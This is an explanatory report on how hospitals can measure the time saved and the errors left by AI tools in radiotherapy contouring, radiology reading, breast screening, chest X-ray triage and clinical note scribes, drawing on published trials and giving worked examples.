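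False positives are quick to correct only when they lie apart from the organ. If Y had instead drawn its outline 2 mm too far out along half of the edge, the clinician would have had to redraw as much of the outline as for X.

### Which measures track correction time

*Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving* (Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2020) introduced added path length and compared it with the older measures. The comparison used scans of 20 lung cancer patients and two kinds of software, one that adapts outlines from a library of earlier patients and one that uses deep learning. A single experienced technician drew the organs by hand and corrected the software's 235 outlines, and every task was timed.

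Kiser, Barman and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations*, repeated the exercise on 329 chest CT scans. Their software outlined the lungs, and a medical student corrected each outline until it covered the whole space that healthy lungs would fill. The table gives each measure's correlation with correction time, where 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The correlations for the two Dice measures are negative because a better score should mean less work.

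| Measure | Vaassen and colleagues | Kiser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added path length | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Surface Dice, no tolerance | −0.69 | −0.48 |
| Hausdorff distance (largest gap between the outlines) | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Dice | −0.32 | −0.25 |

The two studies used different kinds of correlation and slightly different versions of the Hausdorff distance, so their rankings of the measures are more comparable than their correlation values. In both, added path length correlated most strongly with correction time, followed by surface Dice, while ordinary Dice correlated only weakly.

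In the second study the median Dice was 0.96, which most papers would report as excellent, but the median correction still took 18.8 minutes. The student did not draw any lungs from scratch, so the time the software saved is unknown. Vaassen and colleagues describe two patients whose software-drawn heart outlines had the same Dice, 0.94. One outline needed 678 cm of new line and saved 6% of the manual time, while the other needed 409 cm and saved 20%.

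Kiser and colleagues also tested a variant of added path length that ignores edits that shrink the outline. Its correlation with correction time was slightly weaker, at 0.65, so trimming an outline evidently takes time too. Tolerance mattered more, since allowing surface Dice a margin of 4 mm weakened its correlation with correction time from −0.48 to −0.23.

Disease could also lower a score without adding work. The software in that study had been trained on patients without lung cancer, and it did worse on every measure when a patient had fluid around the lungs. But corrections took 19.1 minutes with fluid and 18.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The student could probably fix large, simple errors quickly with tools such as a brush of adjustable size.

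Added path length has two weaknesses as a guide for buyers. The first is that the figures in the table compare the model's outline with the corrected one, so nobody can calculate them until the outline has been corrected. When Vaassen and colleagues instead compared the software's outlines with separately drawn manual ones, the correlation was still 0.81. The second, more serious weakness is that added path length predicts minutes of correction, but time saved also depends on how fast people draw that organ by hand. The correlation between added path length and the share of manual time saved was only −0.38.

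They suggest that a department time 5 to 10 patients, work out how path length relates to minutes in that department, and use this to estimate the time saved for a larger group. That seems sensible, though it is based on one technician's work, and one member of the team worked for the company that supplied the software.

### Contouring in the clinic

The best recent test is in *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model* (Delopoulos, Marschner et al., 2025). It timed two senior physicians as they outlined nine chest organs in lung cancer patients about to be treated at a Munich hospital, on a radiotherapy machine with a built-in MRI scanner. The physicians corrected the models' outlines for 11 patients and drew outlines by hand for 11 others. The median total time was 12.5 minutes with the models and about 25 minutes by hand.

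| Organ | Median time by hand | Median time to check and correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 384 s | 28 s | −93% |
| Right lung | 375 s | 35 s | −91% |
| Heart | 119 s | 56 s | −53% |
| Aorta | 116 s | 92 s | −21% |
| Oesophagus | 146 s | 161 s | +10% |
| Trachea | 72 s | 87 s | +21% |
| Left bronchial tree | 70 s | 86 s | +23% |

The three increases are about 15 seconds each and could be chance. Nearly all of the saving came from the lungs. The medians for the other seven organs add up to 672 seconds by hand and 583 with the models, a saving of 13%, though adding medians is only roughly valid. The hospital's planning software had no automatic tool for outlining lungs, so the physicians had been drawing these very large organs by hand. The technician in the 2020 study had such a tool. A department that already has one would probably save far less than half its time with the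 same models.

The geometric scores mostly correlated weakly with correction time, with exceptions such as added path length for the spinal canal (0.77) and the left lung (0.73). For the left bronchial tree, higher Dice scores even went with longer corrections. Eleven patients are too few to overturn the earlier findings, since a group that small can easily fail to show a moderate correlation. Delopoulos and colleagues think small errors close to a tumour take much of a physician's attention but hardly change the score. They conclude that a hospital has no obvious way to predict which organs will behave like this.

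A physician's opinion did not predict the time saved either. Before the team installed the models, a physician reviewed 129 outlines of six of the organs and considered 110 of them usable without changes. The six included the oesophagus, but in the clinic its outlines took longer to correct than to draw. People probably check outlines more strictly when they will be used to treat a patient with radiation.

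The recorded times also leave out about 3 minutes per patient for running the models and using the interface, in a workflow that included moving the file to the planning computer on a USB stick. If the physician had to wait for all of that time, the time saving would fall from 50% to 38%.

In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* (Costin, Marcu and Marcu, 2026), a study of 50 patients with head and neck cancer, manual contouring of ten organs took about 21 minutes. The software took about half a minute, but a physicist's checks and corrections brought the total to a little over 9 minutes. (The paper prints 21.20, 0.33 and 9.25 minutes, but its ratios fit only if the digits after the point are seconds.) The software alone was 38 times faster than manual contouring, but only 2.3 times faster with checking and correction included. This saving may not carry over to other clinics,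 because the physicist corrected each outline to match an existing manual one. In ordinary use, a clinician would have no manual outline to copy, but would also be free to accept an outline that differed a little.

The same software outlined another 29 organs that the department had not routinely contoured. These outlines let Costin and colleagues see that some of the organs received more radiation than guidelines allow, which benefits patients. The outlines save no time, however, because the department had spent none on contouring those organs by hand, and somebody has to check the new outlines before relying on them.

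What counts as the whole task also changes the percentage. At a Taiwanese hospital, Chen, Lee and colleagues, in *Geometric accuracy and time efficiency evaluation of a deep learning auto-segmentation system*, found that correcting the software's outlines took 11.2 minutes where drawing them took 21.8, a saving of 48.6%. But the software did not cover every organ that the treatment plan required. For the full set, the time fell from 35.3 minutes to 24.7, or 30%. Both percentages describe the same 10.6 minutes, and a department planning its staffing needs the lower one. (GE Healthcare made the prototype, and some of its employees were among the researchers.)

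A low Dice score does not always mean that an outline needs much correction. In that study, the software's jawbone outlines scored only 0.41 against the doctors' own manual outlines, but the doctors changed them so little that the versions before and after correction had a Dice of 0.98. The doctors weighed each error by how close the organ was to the high-dose region and how serious a side effect could be, rather than trying to fix every one.

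Manual contouring time differs so much between departments that the minutes saved in one are a poor guide to the minutes saved in another. Doolan, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems*, reported that manually contouring the head and neck organs their clinic draws took 97 minutes, compared with 21 and 35 minutes in the two studies above. The organ lists differed, and presumably the drawing habits did too. Each of the five products saved between 74 and 93 of those 97 minutes. The product with the lowest median Dice, 0.82, saved an average of 39.8 minutes over all body sites, more than the 36.6 minutes saved by a product with a Dice of 0.86.

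These are savings in staff time, and they bring a patient's treatment forward only if contouring is the step delaying it. The exception is a form of radiotherapy in which doctors adapt the plan at each session. The patient lies immobilised in the machine while the doctors correct that day's outlines, so faster correction also shortens the patient's wait.

### When a model marks findings for a radiologist

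A detection aid marks possible findings, such as lung nodules, on a scan that a radiologist still reads. The marks can shorten the search, but the radiologist has to check each one. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiology down in some ways, because "we need to track down all of the detections" and separate the false from the true.

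Small changes in reading time can have large effects on waiting time. Suppose an aid places three marks on the average scan, each takes 20 seconds to dismiss or confirm, and the aid does nothing to shorten the search. Reading time would rise from 10 minutes to 11. In the one-radiologist department described earlier, where 4.8 scans arrive per hour, traffic intensity would rise from 0.8 to 0.88 and the average wait from 40 minutes to 81. If the aid instead cut reading time to 9 minutes, the average wait would fall to 23 minutes. This saving would reach every patient in the queue, unlike the saving from a triage model.

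Researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared 19,190 chest CT scans from before the hospital introduced nodule-detecting software with 20,133 read with it. The adjusted median reporting time fell from 21.3 minutes to 18.2 (Hall, 2026, *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*).

The average includes readers with very different gains. Thoracic radiologists, who specialise in the chest, became 25% faster, while general radiologists became only 2.6% faster. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the software and a good fit with the workflow matter as much as having the software. A department staffed mainly by general radiologists should expect a gain close to the lower figure.

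The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of scans. The researchers took times from the image system's logs, which include interruptions, and compared one period with another, so other changes could have contributed to the savings. The largest saving, nearly 12 minutes, was on scans timed to the heartbeat, and help with lung nodules alone seems unlikely to save that much. The researchers also did not test whether the reports were as accurate as before, so some of the time saved could have come from radiologists accepting the software's marks without looking further.

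### When a model drafts the text

An ambient scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. Randomised trials have found that these tools save time, but less than the speed of drafting would suggest.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties received one of two AI scribes or worked as usual. Doctors with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time in their notes than the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

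UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the control group. The 23-second difference is modest, and would save a doctor with 20 visits a day less than 8 minutes. But the average covers all notes, and the doctors used the scribe in only about 30% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it would be about 78 seconds each.

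Heavier use seems to bring a larger saving. In a University of Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians started using an AI scribe in three randomly chosen waves, and they used it for a median of 71% of their notes. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the scribe saved about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) of note-writing per eight-hour day. The reduction in work outside working hours was about 11 minutes, but it was no longer statistically significant after they removed extreme values created by converting the raw logs to a standard day.

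The largest observational study measured total time in the electronic record as well as time spent on notes. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record as a whole, so some of the time saved on notes apparently went to other work there. According to TechTarget, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation and saw about one more patient a week. They chose to use it that often, so they may have been the clinicians it suited best.

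Other studies also found that saved minutes rarely shorten the visit or let a clinic see many more patients:

- In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, a comparison with similar clinicians, users spent 1.8 fewer minutes in notes per appointment. After-hours documentation, appointment length and the number of appointments did not change.
- Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, reports on 169 consultations in Singapore that trained observers timed in person. Documentation fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.5, but total time per patient, at 13.7 and 13.2 minutes, did not change significantly. Doctors looked at their patients for 77% of the consultation instead of 70%.
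- *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated primary care visits. Documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, yet visits were not significantly shorter once the researchers counted the time for reviewing and editing the draft.

Emergency departments may gain more, because doctors there see patients back to back. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors spent 72.6 fewer seconds on documentation per patient with an AI scribe, which would be about 24 minutes over a shift of 20 patients. Few doctors would use it for all 20, and the study was observational.

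Editing does not seem to get faster with practice. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, examined logs from a Swedish health care provider and found a median editing time of 93 seconds per note, with no significant fall over continued use. That figure is inflated by pauses while a note was open, but it misses edits made later in the patient's record. It also excludes 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Clinicians may have accepted these as they were, corrected them elsewhere or thrown them away, and the time saved is very different in each case. Clinicians estimated that their time per note fell from 6.69 minutes to 4.72, but this estimate came from 177 committed users, and the researchers included employees of the scribe's maker.

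Drafting tools for radiologists work on the same principle. Rad AI sells software that writes the impression, the summary at the end of a radiology report, from the findings the radiologist has dictated. Imaging Technology News reports that it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, but that figure comes from the vendor, so a hospital should time its own radiologists before planning around it.

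Drafting tools can save less time on short texts, such as replies to patients' messages. Suppose a nurse answers a message in 90 seconds. If reading a draft against the message and the patient's record takes 45 seconds and editing it takes 30, the draft saves 15 seconds. A tool of the same quality would save much more time on a discharge letter that takes 15 minutes to write, because checking would be a smaller share of the work.

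### Errors in a draft and the cost of finding them

Drafted notes contain the same two kinds of error as outlines. The doctors in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* rated drafts for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (statements with no basis in the conversation) and biased language. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a 2026 report from a Dutch-speaking clinic, the scribe replaced the stomach drug pantoprazole with the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol with a statement that the patient was having no fun. One draft advised the patient to continue chemotherapy, which was outside the cardiologist's remit.

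Wrong material in a draft note is often quicker to fix than missing material. A clinician spots plant care in a medication list at once and deletes it, but has to remember the conversation to notice an omission. A plausible wrong dose is an exception, because the clinician has to look it up. In the trial with 238 doctors, users of both scribes reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and any that they miss end up in the signed note.

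AI drafts may still be better notes overall. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), though 18 pairs are too few to draw much from the accuracy difference. If the draft is more thorough than the note the clinician would have written, comparing only the time each takes understates the tool's value.

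Counting edits is easier than timing people. In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026), who work for the scribe vendor Knowtex, define "effort reduction" as the share of the model's text that the clinician keeps in the signed note. They also propose comparing that share with the time clinicians spend reviewing, because clinicians who keep nearly everything and spend almost no time on review are probably signing without reading.

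The share of text a clinician keeps is useful when compared with review time. Suppose a clinician keeps 490 words of a 500-word draft, or 98%. If finding the ten wrong words took four minutes, and writing the note would have taken five, the tool saved one minute. If the clinician spent five seconds on the draft, the tool saved nearly five minutes, but nobody checked the note. The share of text kept is 98% in both cases. A hospital that uses this measure should also record how much text the clinician had to add, because a very short draft can score 100%.

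### How to time people fairly

A hospital can run its own timing study in a few weeks. Most published studies get at least one of the following points wrong.

1. **Use the same cases in both arms.** Different patients bring different amounts of work. The same clinician should do each case with and without the model, with a gap long enough to forget the first attempt. Researchers in *Clinical evaluation of multi-atlas based segmentation of lymph node regions* waited at least a week and varied the order, and Doolan and colleagues waited at least six weeks and hid the earlier outlines. Nobody can hold the same consultation twice, so a trial of a scribe should assign clinicians or clinic days at random instead.
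2. **Time several of the people who will use it.** In *CT-based auto-segmentation of multiple target volumes for all-in-one radiotherapy*, two oncologists corrected the same model's outlines for rectal cancer patients. One took 164 seconds per patient on average and the other 671, although their manual times were much closer, at 1,515 and 1,858 seconds.
3. **Allow a learning period.** An Australian emergency department, in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, gave staff a week to get used to a scribe and left that week out of the analysis. The hospital should still record those times, since new staff will go through the same week.
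4. **Decide what to do with idle time before starting.** A clinician who takes a phone call with a note open is not editing. The Munich physicians paused the stopwatch, which is accurate but relies on their remembering. Logs remember everything, including lunch, so anyone using them needs a cut-off fixed in advance and should report the result with and without the longest times.
5. **Count review in both arms.** In many departments a second person checks manual work too. *Automatic segmentation software in locally advanced rectal cancer* added the reviewer's time to both the manual and the automatic totals. If the hospital counts that check only for the model, it understates the saving, and if it drops the check only for the model, it overstates it.
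6. **Include the work around the model.** This means waiting, moving files, the organs or notes that the model does not cover, and the cases in which staff did not use its output.

Using the same cases also makes the study smaller. Suppose the time saved varies between cases with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of 3 minutes. It needs about 8 × 36 / 9 = 32 cases, each done both ways. If the two arms had different patients, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes in each, the hospital would need about 114 patients per arm (16 × 64 / 9, using the earlier rule of thumb for waiting times).

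The results should include the share of cases in which the model slowed the work. The library-based software that Vaassen and colleagues tested saved a median of 40% of the manual time, but one outline took more than four times as long to correct as to draw by hand. Staff can limit such losses by rejecting a bad output early. If repairing an outline would take 30 minutes and drawing a new one takes 20, a clinician who starts again after a 3-minute check finishes in 23 minutes instead of 33.

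## Decide which cases a person reviews and count the errors that remain

Checking takes staff time, but a hospital can choose how many cases its staff check. A radiologist can read every scan without the model, only the scans the model flags, or every scan with the model's flags shown. Each choice leaves a different number of missed cases and false alarms, even with the same model and threshold.

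### One model, three results

In the opening section's example, 50 of the 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the model flags 45 of those along with 95 healthy scans. Suppose a radiologist working without the model finds 85% of the bleeds and correctly clears 95% of the healthy scans. A flagged scan probably gets a closer look, so suppose the radiologist confirms 95% of the flagged bleeds. A radiologist who reads every scan with the flags shown also finds, say, 3 of the 5 bleeds that the model missed.

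| Arrangement | Scans read | Bleeds found | Bleeds missed | False positives left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 1,000 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| Radiologist reads flagged scans only | 140 | 42.75 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| Radiologist reads all scans, flags shown | 1,000 | 45.75 | 4.25 | 47.5 |

(The fractions are averages over many batches of 1,000.)

The model's 5 false negatives are final only if the radiologist reads just the flagged scans, because nobody then opens the other 860. That arrangement also removes nearly all the false positives, because a healthy patient gets a wrong report only if the model and the radiologist both make a mistake. The estimate of 4.75 remaining false positives is probably too low, because a harmless bright spot that the model flags may well mislead the radiologist too.

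Reading only the flagged scans seems the best trade-off, since it finds as many bleeds as the radiologist alone with 86% less reading. But this assumes the radiologist confirms 95% of the flagged bleeds. At 90%, the total found would drop to 40.5, and the rate needed to match the radiologist alone is about 94%.

The trade-off also depends on the threshold. At the loose threshold from the opening section, the model flags 334 scans, including 49 of the bleeds. At the same confirmation rate, the radiologist would find 46.55 bleeds, more than by reading all 1,000 scans with the stricter flags. The model scored the 4 extra bleeds low, and they may be hard for people too, but even if the radiologist recognised only half of them, the total would be 44.75. A hospital that leaves unflagged scans unread should therefore use a much looser threshold than one that only reorders a queue.

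Reading the other 860 scans at ten minutes each takes about 143 hours and finds 3 more bleeds, which is about 48 hours of a radiologist's time per bleed. It also adds about 43 false positives. For head scans, the hospital has little choice but to read them all, because an unflagged scan may show a tumour or a stroke that the model cannot detect. Reading only flagged cases makes more sense in screening, where the model looks for the one disease the test is meant to find.

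### One reader or two in breast screening

A hospital can also vary how many people read each case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries struggle to find enough radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, tested whether a model's score could determine which mammograms need a second reader.

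In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw every score. The software marked suspicious spots only on mammograms scoring 8 to 10, and the radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. They were instructed to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

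The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that appeared later.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
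|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading required 44% fewer readings than standard double reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding a second reader increased detection by 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. AI-supported reading used only one reader for most women and still found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 than double reading. Because the trial tested the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the top 1% together, it cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

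The trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. These include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in the AI group. The rate in that group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The new arrangement met the criterion because 18% is just under the 20% limit, but the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance.

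Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 against 93, going by the rates). Sensitivity here counts both screen-detected and interval cancers, so it rose mainly because screening found more. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next round or later. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those women does them no good. Comparing the number of cancers found in each group at the next round would help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

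The trial also counted readings rather than reading time. A mammogram with a score of 10 may take longer to read than one with a score of 2, so the saving in time could be smaller than 44%. According to AJMC, Gommers suggested that radiologists could use the time for other clinical work, "which might shorten the waiting times for patients", though that would depend on how the hospital used the time.

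A software update can change which mammograms get one reader and which get two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so about half as many of these cancers would have had only one reader. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers.

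*PRAIM Studie*, a much larger German study, also found a higher detection rate with AI. It covered 463,094 women whose mammograms were all double-read, and radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of them. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

### Letting software clear normal X-rays

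In MASAI at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including the low-scoring ones. Some products report the clearest cases with no human reader. In September 2026 the company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal by itself. At least one radiologist still reads all the mammograms it does not report, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. MASAI did not test reporting without a radiologist.

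Researchers have studied autonomous reporting most for chest X-rays, which hospitals take in large numbers and many of which are normal. The largest recent British test was a silent trial, in which the software ran on real patients' X-rays but did not affect their care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial product on 63,083 X-rays from five NHS hospital sites over a year. It classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the software disagreed with the radiologist's report and found 31 clinically significant misses.

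Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still have read the 50,661 that the software called abnormal. Among the 12,422 X-rays that nobody would have read, 31 were misses, about 1 in 400. The true rate may be higher, because a disease that both the software and the radiologist overlooked would not show up as a disagreement.

How much work the software can remove depends on how many misses the hospital will accept. In a Danish study, radiologists classed 1,231 of 1,961 chest X-rays as "remarkable", meaning they showed something worth reporting, and 730 as unremarkable. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the share of each group that the software cleared at three thresholds. Converted into X-rays, the results are:

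| Sensitivity for remarkable X-rays | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 9% |
| 99% | 344 | 12 | 18% |
| 98% | 385 | 25 | 21% |

Going from the strictest threshold to the middle one doubles the work removed and adds about 11 mistakes. The next step removes another 3% of X-rays and adds about 13 more mistakes, so a department would need a good reason to take it.

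The radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, so they missed something in about 158 of the remarkable X-rays, far more than the software did at any of these thresholds. But the software's mistakes were worse on average. HCPLive reports critical misses of 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for radiologists, and according to AuntMinnie this difference appeared when the researchers set the software to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists. At a sensitivity of 98% or above, the software had fewer critical misses than the reports, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. The study's lead author, Louis Plesner, says the software's mistakes were more severe because radiologists know why the patient came in and the software doesn't have that information. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist if it reports alone.

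Published figures for the share of work removed are hard to compare because some are percentages of all X-rays and others are percentages of normal ones. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, the software identified half of the normal X-rays, or 15% of the chest X-ray workload. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies and gives a range of 15% to 99.8% for the share sorted, but this range mixes the two kinds of percentage. Its 28% for an earlier Danish study, for example, is the share of normal X-rays cleared, which is only about 8% of all X-rays.

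The 99.8% comes from an Indian study of about a million X-rays, in which the software cleared nearly everything. It missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, a third. Only about 1 in 1,000 of the cleared X-rays was abnormal, because disease was rare. Rare disease also makes a negative predictive value of 99% easy to reach in breast screening.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. The only large study they include from real working conditions is by Vasilev's own team in Moscow. Its software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, roughly 1 in 1,100 of those cleared. The review also lists a specificity of 100% for the software, with no false positives among some 260,000 flagged X-rays. That is hard to believe in preventive screening, where, by the review's own estimate, 1% to 20% of X-rays are abnormal. Perhaps the calculation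 counted every flagged X-ray as abnormal.

### Who carries the remaining risk

The patient bears the medical risk of a missed finding, but it is unsettled who is legally responsible for it. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British radiation rules require a human operator to sign off each report, so fully autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK for now. Instructions for radiology software usually make the professional who uses it responsible for the decision, which makes little sense if no professional saw the X-ray. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and no court decisions have settled the question yet.

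Nash and colleagues raise several practical problems too. There is no agreed definition of "normal", and an X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with a chronic lung condition may not be normal for a 20-year-old. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, and software given only the image cannot recommend one. British data protection law lets people opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so the hospital would still need a way for a person to review X-rays. Radiologists would also be left with the harder cases, which could tire them, and seeing fewer normal X-rays could shift their sense of what normal looks like.

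One suggestion is for radiologists to read a random sample of the X-rays that the software clears. The sample has to be large to detect a change in the miss rate. If the five NHS sites had re-read 5% of the cleared X-rays, they would have looked at about 620 in a year and expected to find one or two of the 31 misses. If the software's miss rate had doubled, they would have expected to find about three, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

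### Running the model after the report

Software can also check the radiologist's work instead of replacing it. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a model's findings differed from 5,289 of 25,104 finished reports. An outside radiologist reviewed these discrepancies and identified 47 clinically relevant findings missing from the reports. The review took less than five hours, or about six minutes per relevant finding. The radiologist spent only about three seconds on each case and may have dismissed some real findings, so 47 is probably a minimum.

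On the 1,000 head scans, the radiologist alone misses 7.5 bleeds. If the model also misses 2 of these, it flags the other 5.5, along with about 90 healthy scans that the radiologist had passed. If a second radiologist reviewed these 96 disagreements and recognised half of the bleeds, the total number of bleeds found would rise to 45.25. This is nearly as many as when the radiologist reads every scan with the flags shown, and it keeps the first radiologist's judgement independent of the model. The drawback is delay, since the missed bleeds are found only after the first report.

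### When readers trust the model too much

The figure of 45.75 bleeds depends on the radiologist finding 3 bleeds in scans the model marked as clear. A radiologist who has learned that the model is usually right may look at those scans less carefully. If the radiologist found none of the 3, the total would be 42.75, the same as if the radiologist had read only the flagged scans, but with 860 more scans to read.

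Researchers call this over-reliance, or automation bias. A reader may overlook a disease because the model did not flag it, or accept a flag that is wrong. The size of the effect is clearest in experiments where researchers control when the model is wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

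| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Such errors would probably be less common in a clinic. In the experiment, nobody's care depended on the answers, the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust, and the researchers may have chosen wrong suggestions that were tempting. Still, the results show that a person who reviews a model's suggestions can't be counted as an independent check.

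Experience is less helpful for predicting who will gain from a model overall. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much a radiologist benefited, and radiologists who did worse without the model did not consistently gain more from it. Whether the model was right made a large difference. A hospital therefore can't safely give the tool only to its junior staff on the assumption that they need it most. It has to measure how its own readers perform with and without the model.

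Faster reading can be a sign of over-reliance on AI, but it can't prove it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months and saved 1.5 seconds per X-ray with AI, or about 7.8 hours in total. They saved time only on X-rays in which the AI found nothing. They may have been sensibly reassured, or they may have stopped looking too soon. To find out which, someone would have to count the diseases they missed on those X-rays. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 crossover experiment in which AI also made reading faster but did not improve accuracy.

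Two features of the MASAI procedure partly guarded against radiologists relying too much on the AI. The radiologists looked at each mammogram before the marks appeared, so they formed their own opinion first, and about 70% of mammograms had no marks. But they could see the score from the start, so a low score might still have made them less careful.

### How much checking is worth the time

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple mathematical model of checking that explains why over-trust is tempting. Lijo, an independent researcher who also builds AI software, tested the model on AI reviewers, not clinicians. The model is useful for thinking about review time, but it is not a sound basis for scheduling radiologists.

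The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

Chance of finding the error = 1 − exp(−V/k)

Here *k* is the average time a person takes to find an error when there is one. If *k* is 5 minutes, a person finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. They find fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

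Suppose that fixing an error during the check takes *R* minutes, and that an error nobody catches costs *c* minutes of work later. In the first minute of checking, the chance of catching something is roughly the draft's error rate divided by *k*, and each catch saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if the error rate is above:

Break-even error rate = k / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, where *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, this is 5/590, or 0.85%. If drafts have a higher error rate than this, the reviewer should keep checking each one until the chance that it contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%.

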